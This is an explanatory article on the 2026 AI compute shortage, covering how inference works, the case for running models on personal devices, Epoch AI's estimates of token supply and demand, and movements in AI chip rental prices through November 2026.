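# Compute scarcity as a reason to run AI models on personal devices

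## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute is the processing power needed to train and use AI models, and it comes from chips, memory and electricity. Most people who use AI language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, rely on compute in data centres that a few companies own or rent. In 2026 demand exceeded the capacity of some of those data centres, and companies limited their customers' usage. Some researchers, developers and journalists took this as a reason to run more AI on phones, laptops and desktops.

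The idea had reached general readers by the summer. After reports that Google could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted, *Google couldn't give Meta enough AI power* (Caswell, 2026) presented the shortage as a reason to run AI locally. *Ditching the cloud for local AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) linked the same idea to planning obstacles for new data centres and to rising prices. The technology executive Gemma Whitehouse, who had heard the proposal from executives, engineers and sales staff within a few weeks, objected in *Why locally hosted models are not the answer* (2026) that hardly any of them understood what running AI at scale involves. Part of that dispute depends on how a model produces an answer.

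### What happens when someone sends a request

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are fixed by training. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Software first splits the request into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and inference then has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the request's tokens at once and stores intermediate results in a cache. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

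Different parts of the hardware limit the two stages. In prefill, the chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for the whole request, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it can work. In decode, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. Most of its arithmetic units are idle during this stage, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Decode is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips, by one standard measure, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold.

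*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2026) estimates how fast a laptop can run a model with 70 billion parameters, which fill about 38 gigabytes in compressed form. It gives Apple's M4 Max, a high-end laptop and desktop chip, a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second. At that rate, the chip can read all the parameters ten or eleven times a second, generating one token each time. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, generates about 90 tokens per second. Vinjam and Narukulla call the laptop's speed entirely adequate for chat, but *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the minimum acceptable speed at roughly 35 tokens per second.

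A data centre has a further advantage besides faster memory, which is that many people use it at the same moment. Under batching, a chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for the next token of every request in the batch. Epoch AI works through the case of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that serves Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's parameters fill 500 gigabytes. Fetching them takes the rack 0.87 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens requires 868 milliseconds of fetching, for one user or for several hundred. Each user with a request of 8,000 tokens adds only about half a millisecond, for reading that user's own cache. For *B* simultaneous users the time is

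868 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds.

With one user, an answer occupies the rack for 868 milliseconds. With 500 users, the rack finishes 500 answers in about 1,118 milliseconds, or 2.2 milliseconds per answer. The time per answer keeps falling up to about 870 users, where arithmetic speed becomes the limit. These figures come from hardware specifications, and real systems run slower.

Cache size limits how many users a batch can usefully serve. Users can share the parameters, but *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a lay guide from the Belgian research institute imec, explains that each user needs a separate cache. Caches grow with context length, the number of tokens the model must take into account when it writes the next one. In Epoch AI's example, requests of 25,000 tokens reduce the useful batch from about 870 users to 130.

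A phone or laptop normally has one user, so it has almost nothing to batch except perhaps simultaneous requests from several apps. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested one Nvidia data-centre chip and got 11 to 20 times more accuracy per unit of energy from batches of 64 requests than from single requests. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (2026) compared two phones with a batched server and found that the phones used about three times as much energy per token.

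A model can run on a personal device only if the device's owner can get its parameters. Developers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot, publish theirs for anyone to download and run, while the parameters of Claude and the largest versions of Gemini stay on the companies' servers.

All of the parameters must then fit into the device's memory, even though many recent models use only some of them for any one token. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. When the chip serves a single user, it only has to fetch the active parameters for each token, so Epoch AI's figure of 868 milliseconds overstates the time for a lone request. But the device still has to store the whole trillion, since the next token may need different ones.

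Quantisation makes models easier to fit in memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory a model needs to a quarter and speeds up decode, because there is less data to fetch. Gschwind writes in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* (2025) that memory footprint mainly determines which models will run on phones and other small devices. Quantisation also reduces accuracy, by about 2.5 percentage points per step of compression in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. At 4 bits, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fits into an Apple desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory, but Kimi K2.6 is far too large. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 gigabytes, and the versions of Google's Gemini Nano that *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists for supported phones have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters.

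### The four premises

The case for on-device inference as an answer to scarcity rests on four claims:

1. Data-centre capacity is scarce.
2. Scarcity restricts who can use AI and on what terms.
3. Devices can do a useful share of the work.
4. Doing the work there reduces dependence on central providers.

Evidence on the first claim includes estimates of supply and demand and rental prices for AI chips. In a compute crunch, demand at current prices exceeds what data centres can serve, and rental prices for AI chips should reflect it. A shortage at one company is weaker evidence, because a provider can run short while capacity exists elsewhere. A separate 2026 Epoch AI article on who uses the world's AI chips finds that a large part of them is not used by the leading laboratories.

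The evidence for the second claim is the limits providers announced and the limits their customers ran into. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, an interview with the compute researcher Lennart Heim, opens with heavy users of Claude who exhausted a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Heim explains that flat subscriptions break down for AI because someone who uses it ten times more heavily costs the provider roughly ten times more, which was never true of e-mail. A provider can respond by raising prices or by rationing use by quota, time of day or type of customer. Heim thinks companies currently prefer to ration.

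Evidence on the third claim comes from tests of small models on real requests, measurements of speed and energy, and figures on what devices people own. The phrase "a useful share" can mislead, because requests differ enormously in how much compute they need. A laptop that answers most of its owner's quick questions may free very little data-centre capacity if the load there comes mainly from other work. Epoch AI expects the compute shortage to be worst for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with long contexts. The main experiments of Saad-Falcon and colleagues cover single questions with single answers. Their headline result is that small models could handle 88.7% of such queries, but this does not show what share of compute those queries use.

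Assessing the fourth claim requires looking at licence terms, hardware prices and the experience of people who already run their own models. The claim can be true even if the first two are false. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* argues for inference on or near devices because of privacy, response time and poor connections in rural areas or disaster zones, and these reasons would still apply if there were more data centres than needed.

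### Five kinds of dependence

"Dependence on central providers" runs together several relationships that on-device inference affects differently.

The most direct form of dependence is on a provider's capacity. Answers can be slow, cut short or refused when the provider's chips are busy. This dependence ends for every request that the user's own device can handle by itself. Dependence on the provider's prices also ends, in the sense that no one charges per token or per month, but the user has to buy the device and pay for its electricity.

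Providers also control permission, meaning which customers, uses and software they accept. In 2026, Anthropic stopped some outside tools, including the open-source agent OpenClaw, from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. No company can cut off a model that is already stored unencrypted on someone's laptop. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list this as a risk, because usage policies are harder to apply there. But a vendor could still control permission for a model that runs on a personal device. Vinjam and Narukulla propose that vendors ship encrypted parameters with a key that works only on a machine the vendor's licensing server has approved.

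Running models locally also depends on someone publishing them, because hardly any laptop owner can train a competitive model. Pete Warden, who develops speech models that run on devices, doubts that the largest companies will push for local models. In an interview in Lorica's *Why AI Wants to Be Local* (2026), he says that local models make very little money and that any company will prefer a service with subscription revenue. If a developer loses interest, a model that people have already downloaded keeps working, but the developer won't release a newer one.

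The last kind is dependence on the supply of hardware. Scarcity may work against the argument here, because a user who leaves the data centre to avoid a shortage may face the same shortage when buying a device. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, reports that the best versions of the new PCs for local AI come with 128 gigabytes of memory. AI data centres also compete for memory, and Heim expects much of the supply to go to AI chips, which would make next year's smartphones more expensive.

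### Other responses to scarcity

The most obvious alternative to on-device inference is to build more data centres. Anthropic made the national case for this in a July 2025 white paper, which Scientific American cites. It projected that the American AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028 to keep its global lead, about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Construction is under way on a huge scale, but speeding it up is difficult. Heim says that chip makers cannot risk having their factories stand half empty, that turbine makers had faced a flat market for a decade, and that memory makers do not have enough factory space. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

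Epoch AI itself expects instead that access to the strongest models will become more expensive, with the most productive users paying for it and everyday users moving to smaller, cheaper models. It does not regard this as a loss for everyday users, because efficiency is improving so fast that small models should soon match today's best. This is the most difficult alternative for the on-device argument to answer because it rests on the same evidence. If a small model is good enough for most questions, a data centre can run it too, processing requests from hundreds of users in a batch. Users would still depend on the provider's capacity, prices and permission, so the choice between running the model on a device and in a data centre depends heavily on how much that dependence matters.

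Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, describe local inference as a practical complement to central infrastructure and would combine the two. Under hybrid routing, software sends easy requests to a small model on the device and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. The user needs the provider less often, but still needs it just as much for the hardest work.

Vinjam and Narukulla make the strongest version of this argument. Under their "separation principle", training belongs in central facilities and inference belongs on hardware near the user, with models distributed like software. They blame the present arrangement on habit, per-token billing and immature software, and they expect large energy savings from abandoning it. Their detailed proposal is less radical than the principle, because it keeps cloud services for the most capable models and includes shared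 office workstations for 10 to 200 people, priced from $15,000 to $250,000. Sharing a workstation this way is self-hosting, where an organisation runs models on servers it owns or rents, and such servers can batch requests. Vinjam and Narukulla also say that consumer hardware could serve 70% to 80% of business requests, but they infer this from how fast the hardware generates tokens, which doesn't measure whether the answers are good enough.

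### The mainframe analogy

Much of this argument rests on a comparison with the move from mainframes, which were large shared machines, to personal computers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that computing performance per watt doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2009. They say the shift came once personal computers could meet their users' needs within a small power budget, without having to outperform mainframes.

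The analogy shows that on-device inference doesn't have to match data-centre models, so long as it is good enough for the task. But it cannot show that the same shift will happen again. The doubling went on for six decades, whereas Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure progress in small models over two years, from 2023 to 2025. What counts as good enough also changes, and people who now hand whole programming projects to agents ask for far more than a chat answer. Data centres also lower the cost of each answer through batching, which shares a set of parameters among hundreds of users, and a personal device loses that saving however efficient its chip becomes.

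## Estimates of how much AI the world's chips can serve

Nobody directly measures how many tokens the world's AI chips could produce, or how many people would use at current prices if providers never turned anyone away. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated supply at 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second and demand at 200 million to 4 billion. It also found that demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, and concluded that a compute crunch was probably near, if it had not already begun. The two ranges overlap, so whether demand already exceeds supply depends heavily on the assumptions behind them.

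### The model, the chips and the requests

A chip can generate far more tokens with a small model than with a large one, so a figure in tokens means little without a reference model. Epoch AI chose Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model from the batching example above. It was then the strongest open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It scored 152, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and eight points below GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Because Moonshot published the model, outsiders can work out how much arithmetic and memory each token needs, which they can't do for GPT-5.5 or Claude.

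The calculation covers only Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, enough for 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks of 72 chips each. The two together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The calculation excludes the other 60%, which includes Google's and Amazon's own chips and Nvidia's older ones.

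Epoch AI considers three kinds of request, each with a 1,000-token answer. General use has 8,000 tokens of input, typical agent work has 25,000, and long agent sessions have 128,000. The figure for general use comes from a16z's *State of AI*, a study of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to over 300 models. The average request there had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, which Epoch AI rounded up. OpenRouter's customers are developers, so someone who types a quick question into a chatbot probably sends much less. The 128,000-token case is based on anecdotal reports of long coding sessions.

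### From hardware specifications to tokens per second

For each stage of inference, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic takes and how long it takes to move parameters and caches in and out of memory, then uses only the longer time. This is a reasonable approximation because one time is usually much longer than the other, and because a chip can do both at once, fetching the parameters for the next layer of the model while it computes the current one.

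A GB200 rack might serve a batch of 500 users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Prefill would last 500 milliseconds, the time its arithmetic takes, since moving the data takes just over one millisecond. Decode would last 1,118 milliseconds, the time calculated earlier for moving the data, since its arithmetic takes only about 250. If the rack ran prefill and decode one after the other, the batch would take about 1.6 seconds.

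Providers can shorten this with a technique called chunked prefill. The rack uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during decode to start reading the next batch of requests. A full cycle then takes as long as the total arithmetic or the total data movement, whichever is longer. For *B* users this is

max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*) milliseconds.

With 500 users, the cycle falls to 1,119 milliseconds and the rack generates about 447,000 tokens per second. At the earlier limit of about 870 users, where the two terms are equal, output levels off at 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 667,000 per second.

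Epoch AI also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass. This roughly triples decode speed for a given batch when memory bandwidth is the limit, but it does not speed up prefill. After these refinements, the theoretical output of a GB200 rack is between 610,000 and 640,000 tokens per second (the article gives both numbers).

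Real racks fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to share the newer model's core design. The runs come from InferenceX, a public collection kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The formula fitted best if the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With those corrections, a GB200 rack writes about 400,000 tokens per second, and one multiplication gives the output of all of them:

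400,000 tokens per second × 27,000 racks = 10.8 billion tokens per second.

The GB300 racks provide the rest of the total, which Epoch AI rounds to 20 billion. The same method gives totals of 6 billion and 500 million for the longer requests.

The correction is large and somewhat uncertain. Without it, the formula overestimated output in the benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output. Even those runs used systems much smaller than a full rack of 72 chips, so the figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation.

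### Why long requests cut the total so sharply

The estimated supply of output tokens falls fortyfold between the shortest requests and the longest. Much of the drop comes from counting only the tokens that the model writes, because an agent reads more for each token it writes in longer requests. At 8,000 tokens of input, the chips read 160 billion tokens per second and write 20 billion. At 25,000 tokens, they read 150 billion and write 6 billion, and at 128,000 tokens, they read 64 billion and write 500 million. If input and output are both counted, capacity falls by a little under two-thirds.

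At each step of a coding session, most of an agent's context is the same as at the step before, so a provider that has kept the cache can skip most of the prefill. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange, so its racks process all 128,000 tokens from the beginning each time. Yet in the same article, it assumes that 80% of the input comes from a cache when it converts Apple's spending on AI into tokens. Applying that assumption to supply would raise the two figures for agent work, perhaps several-fold at 25,000 tokens, although stored caches take up memory and the chips still have to fetch them during decode. This matters for Epoch AI's conclusion because it expects the crunch mainly in long-context work.

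### How much of that capacity exists for customers

The estimate assumes that all the racks served Kimi K2.6 day and night, but some were used for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI, for example, uses its chips for research and training as well as for serving around one billion users.

Some of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind its chip counts, tracks chips that their makers have delivered, whether or not they are running. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It counts different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales through 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation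 takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were in operation by the end of that year, and if it takes two, about 12 million. The delay matters more for the GB300 than for older chips because Nvidia had only just begun to sell it in quantity.

These estimates also depend on the model. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin while Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve. If that difference is all chip time, the same racks running GPT-5.5 could generate about 5 billion tokens per second on short requests, 1.6 billion on medium ones and 130 million on the longest. Demand for the best models has also shifted to newer ones since May. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had a record score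 of 174, which was 22 points above Kimi K2.6.

All of this lowers the estimate, while including the missing 60% of the world's chips would raise it. Those chips are generally older or less well documented, so multiplying the estimate by two and a half is not a reliable way to account for them. There is no particular reason to expect the errors to cancel out, though they may roughly do so.

### Three ways to guess at demand

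On the demand side Epoch AI has no model, only proxies, and it describes all of them as imperfect.

Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products in the spring of 2026. This figure very likely includes input tokens, so Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token and estimates about 130 million output tokens per second. That is less than 1% of the estimated capacity for short requests. But many of these tokens are probably used for the summaries above search results, which a much smaller model can write. Google also largely uses its own chips, which the supply estimate leaves out.

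The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that an earlier total of this kind mostly reflects computing effort, not real usage or practical value. Computing effort is the right thing to count when estimating capacity, but tokens measure it badly because a token from a small search model takes far less chip time than one from Kimi K2.6.

The second proxy covers all providers. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put worldwide traffic at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second, which is four times Google's traffic. Epoch AI compares this figure directly with its estimate of how many output tokens the world's chips can generate, and finds that the chips could handle short and medium requests.

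This comparison is harsher than the one it made for Google. A total that includes Google's traffic must also consist mostly of input. Converting it in the same way gives about 560 million output tokens per second at 8,000 tokens of input, 190 million at 25,000 and 40 million at 128,000. Each is 3% to 8% of the corresponding capacity. Exponential View later published a higher count, over 30 quadrillion tokens a month, according to a summary of *The State of the AI Economy*. Serving that many would take 6% to 18% of the chips counted at the end of 2025, and the industry has installed many more since.

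A more basic weakness of traffic as a measure of demand is that it only includes requests that were served, so in a shortage it is limited by supply. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July that the company continued to be "supply constrained" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), so its customers presumably wanted more tokens than they got.

To get around this, the third proxy is based on people with generous access. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At 25 input tokens per output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If those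 14 million people all used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, which is Epoch AI's range for demand.

The lower end is believable, and may be too low for programmers, because Meta's average includes employees who write no code. The upper end is implausible as a measure of current demand, because it takes a spending limit for some engineers at one very rich company, assumes they reach it every day, and applies it to 14 million programmers worldwide. At $300 a day each, they would spend about $1.5 trillion a year. Exponential View expects the whole generative AI industry to take in $175 billion in 2026, according to the same summary of *The State of the AI Economy*. Four billion tokens per second may be a fair guess at what programmers would use if their employers did not care about the cost, but Epoch AI presents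 it as possible demand at current prices.

### When demand would overtake supply

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.9, each year. Starting from a supply *S* and a demand *D*, the number of years until they meet is

ln(*S* ÷ *D*) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4).

For short requests and low demand, supply starts out 100 times larger, and the formula gives 4.6 ÷ 1.08, or about 4.3 years. The other combinations of Epoch AI's figures give very different dates:

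| Input per request | Supply (tokens per second) | Demand of 200 million | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 4.5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | already past |

In the last case, demand is eight times supply from the start. Even the starting point is approximate, because the chip count dates from the end of 2025 and most of the demand figures date from spring 2026.

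The growth rates are as doubtful as the levels. Epoch AI took the tenfold figure from a year of Google's traffic and from Exponential View's totals, but more recent figures from Google suggest slower growth. In October 2025, Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens per month, more than 20 times the total a year earlier. By May 2026 the total had reached about 3.2 quadrillion, a growth rate of less than fivefold a year. Traffic from developers and businesses that call Google's models directly rose from 7 billion tokens per minute in the autumn of 2025 to 16 billion the following spring and 22 billion in July. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion in October, about 4.6 times the figure a year earlier. Google was short of capacity for at least part of that time, so demand may have grown faster than traffic.

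*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which agrees with the estimate from May. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continues, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate.

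Supply also depends on memory and on communication between chips, not only on raw computing power. Jason Li, also at Epoch AI, has built an index that accounts for both, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in one year by this measure, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

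The dates in the table are very sensitive to these revisions. If demand grows 4.6-fold and supply 3.4-fold, the 4.5 months become 16 months and the 4.3 years become 15 years. If both grow 4.6-fold, demand never catches up with supply. The two 4.6-fold figures measure different things, so their match is weak evidence, but much of the predicted crunch does depend on tenfold growth continuing.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) instead estimate supply from projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need. They estimate that two years of chip production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Even the low end would be more than one agent for each of the 14 million programmers in the demand estimate. The rest of the title raises the question of whether there is work for these agents,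 which is nearly the opposite of the worry in May.

Forecasts have been wrong in the other direction too. An earlier forecast, Exponential View's *Will genAI cause a compute crunch?*, predicted that generative AI would use only about 34% of the world's AI computing supply by 2028 and that computing power would stay cheap and widely available. By the estimates in Epoch AI's article on the frontier labs, the five best-equipped AI developers alone had 35% to 45% of that supply at the end of 2025, including what they used for training.

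The evidence makes a shortage plausible for agents that run large models on long contexts, where capacity is smallest and demand seems to be growing fastest, but gives little reason to expect one for ordinary chat. Measured traffic is far below the estimated capacity in all three settings. If customers still ran into limits in 2026, the causes must largely be factors the calculation leaves out, such as chips reserved for training, models bigger than Kimi K2.6, peaks during working hours, or one company running short while another had spare capacity. Chip rental prices respond to all of these factors, so they are a more direct test of scarcity.

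### The claim that serving everyone would take 100 million chips

Research on on-device models sometimes cites a much more dramatic figure. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures how fast language models run on phones, and opens with the case for running them there. It describes a future in which people spend about 5% of their day using language models. According to the paper, serving the global population with a model such as GPT-4 at 50 tokens per second would then require roughly 100 million H100 chips, each capable of 60 trillion operations per second.

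If this means eight billion people at once, the chips could not serve them all with GPT-4. Together, these people would receive 400 billion tokens per second, and 100 million such chips could perform only 15 billion operations for each token. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for every token, so it could have at most 7.5 billion active parameters, and models of that size run on laptops. Either the model must be far smaller than GPT-4, or far fewer people must be using it at once.

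Wang and colleagues refer to Nvidia's product page for the chips and to an earlier paper for the 5%. The whole calculation is in an appendix to that earlier paper, in which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MobileLLM*, all of them at Meta, introduced a family of very small models for phones. They multiply

7.88 billion people × 5% × 220 billion operations per token × 50 tokens per second

and divide by 60 trillion operations per second. The result is 72 million chips, which they round up to 100 million. So the hidden assumption concerns simultaneous use. If everyone spends 5% of the day with a model and spreads the time evenly, 394 million people are using it at any given moment. The 5% comes from the time that people spend on YouTube and Instagram, about 35 hours a month in total. The 220 billion comes from an unofficial report about the size of GPT-4.

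Several of these inputs are questionable, some making the estimate too low and others too high. Liu and colleagues count one operation per parameter instead of two, which halves the result. They also assume, as they acknowledge, requests of a few hundred tokens, and they leave no margin for busy hours. But 50 tokens per second is several times faster than people read, and 60 trillion operations per second is roughly the H100's rating for 32-bit arithmetic. Providers now widely use 8-bit arithmetic for inference, for which the chip is rated at close to 2,000 trillion. With two operations per parameter, 8-bit arithmetic and the 65% efficiency that Epoch AI found on Nvidia chips, the same formula gives about 7 million H100s. This figure leaves out the work of processing the input and the limits of memory bandwidth, so the true number would be higher. However, the world already had something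 like 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

The two estimates can be compared in tokens per second. Sending 50 to each of 394 million people takes 19.7 billion, almost exactly what Epoch AI estimates 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer chips could generate with Kimi K2.6 on short requests. These chips are much faster than the H100. Kimi K2.6 is also a far better model than GPT-4 was, though it has only 32 billion active parameters, compared with the 220 billion Liu and colleagues assumed.

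Even the uncorrected figure of 100 million is more attainable than it sounds. Liu and colleagues compared it to 160 companies of Meta's size, at a time when Meta expected to have about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates in its article on the frontier labs that Meta owned about 2.3 million by the end of 2025, so 100 million would then have equaled the holdings of about 43 Metas. If the world's total keeps growing at the rate Emberson found, it will pass 100 million in the spring of 2027.

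Liu and colleagues concluded from their calculation that models have to become smaller, and they built models with 125 million and 350 million parameters. With 350 million parameters instead of 220 billion, their formula gives about 115,000 H100s for the whole world. That is less than half the number of chips in Colossus 1, a single data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from Elon Musk's company xAI in 2026. The reduction comes entirely from the model's smaller size and does not depend on where the model runs.

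## What chip rental prices show

Companies can rent AI chips instead of buying them. Rents are quoted in US dollars per chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 chips for a year costs about $17.5 million. Published rents differ widely. CF Benchmarks, which calculates reference prices for financial markets, notes in the documentation for its own index that no single, transparent reference price is widely established.

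### Spot, on-demand and contract prices

An on-demand customer pays the provider's posted price and makes no commitment. A spot customer rents spare capacity at a price that moves with the market. A contract customer negotiates terms privately, commits to months or years, and usually pays part of the rent in advance.

On-demand prices are a poor measure of scarcity. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia makes), providers leave these prices unchanged for long periods and adjust them only when too many chips are idle or none are left. In a shortage, chips therefore sell out before the price moves. Most of the money is in contracts, and SemiAnalysis regards the one-year contract as the most sensitive sign of a tightening market, because smaller customers use it and large ones use it for extra capacity. AI laboratories dominate four- and five-year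 contracts, which often cover 24,000 chips or more.

In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a finding by the data company Silicon Data that long-term chip rentals were not always cheaper than on-demand ones, because some buyers paid extra to be sure of getting chips. Customers would normally expect a lower rent for a longer commitment.

The two most cited sources of prices measure different parts of this market. Every month SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers what they pay or charge for a one-year contract on Nvidia's H100, and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against actual deals, some of which it arranged itself. Ornn, which runs a market for financial contracts on computing power, says in *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* that it builds its index from completed trades, not surveys or scraped offers.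 *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes planned futures contracts that use this index to track spot prices. The investor Tunguz estimates that spot prices react about 90 days sooner than contract prices.

### The fall to 2025 and the rise to April 2026

In the first half of 2023, one-year H100 contracts cost between $2.70 and $3.40 per chip-hour, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By October 2025 the range was $1.45 to $1.95, and its midpoint had fallen 44% to $1.70. Providers had plenty of chips and competed to keep them in use, and most observers expected prices to fall further once Nvidia's newer and more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

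Instead, the midpoint rose to $2.35 in March 2026 and $2.40 in April. The same contract had cost as much in the spring of 2024, but by 2026 the H100 was two years older and a much faster chip was on sale.

The strongest evidence of a shortage that spring was the lack of chips at any price. On-demand H100s sold out in February. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), half the providers it asked had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The shortage did not show up in SemiAnalysis' other H100 index, an hourly average that relies heavily on large cloud companies' prices. That index was $2.84 in October and $2.80 in March.

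Rental prices for Blackwell chips rose even faster. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, gives Ornn's April price as $4.08, up from $2.75 two months earlier. Tunguz, using the same index, found that the price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. CoreWeave, a large AI chip rental company, had already raised its prices by more than 20% and begun requiring three-year contracts from smaller customers, up from one year.

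SemiAnalysis attributed the surge in demand to AI agents and to image and video generation. It concluded that rental prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall, and they rose for about another half a year.

### The cooling of November 2026

Much of the news about falling rents in late November comes from a single report that SemiAnalysis sent to institutional clients on 24 November, as the Taiwanese newspaper article *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (自由時報, 2026) shows. The report concerned Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and also rents chips to Anthropic and Google. According to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026), SpaceX had cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12. Small customers would now pay about as much as Anthropic and Google.

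SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5, below the going rate of $6.53. By itself, this is weak evidence of falling demand, because a lab that receives newer chips can give up older ones. But in the spring, labs had been renewing their leases on old chips, which kept them from smaller customers.

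Ornn's index, a separate source, shows that by late November the price of renting a B300, a later Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October. The H200 had fallen 16% and the B200 about 9% since early November. The Information did its own reporting among people who trade in chips. Its article *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* raises the possibility that some start-ups had rented too much. However, subletting doesn't always indicate a surplus, since SemiAnalysis had heard of tenants subletting chips in March too, when the market was at its tightest.

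Musk replied publicly on 28 November. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he confirmed that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, but said that SpaceX's average rent was rising because large, tightly connected clusters cost more. SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an obvious interest in high rents. But 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports that he was also looking for chips to rent. SpaceX wanted to run Grok on rented GB300s, which are also Blackwell chips, and use its own chips at the Colossus 2 data centre for training. Musk would consider only chips that were already installed and had power.

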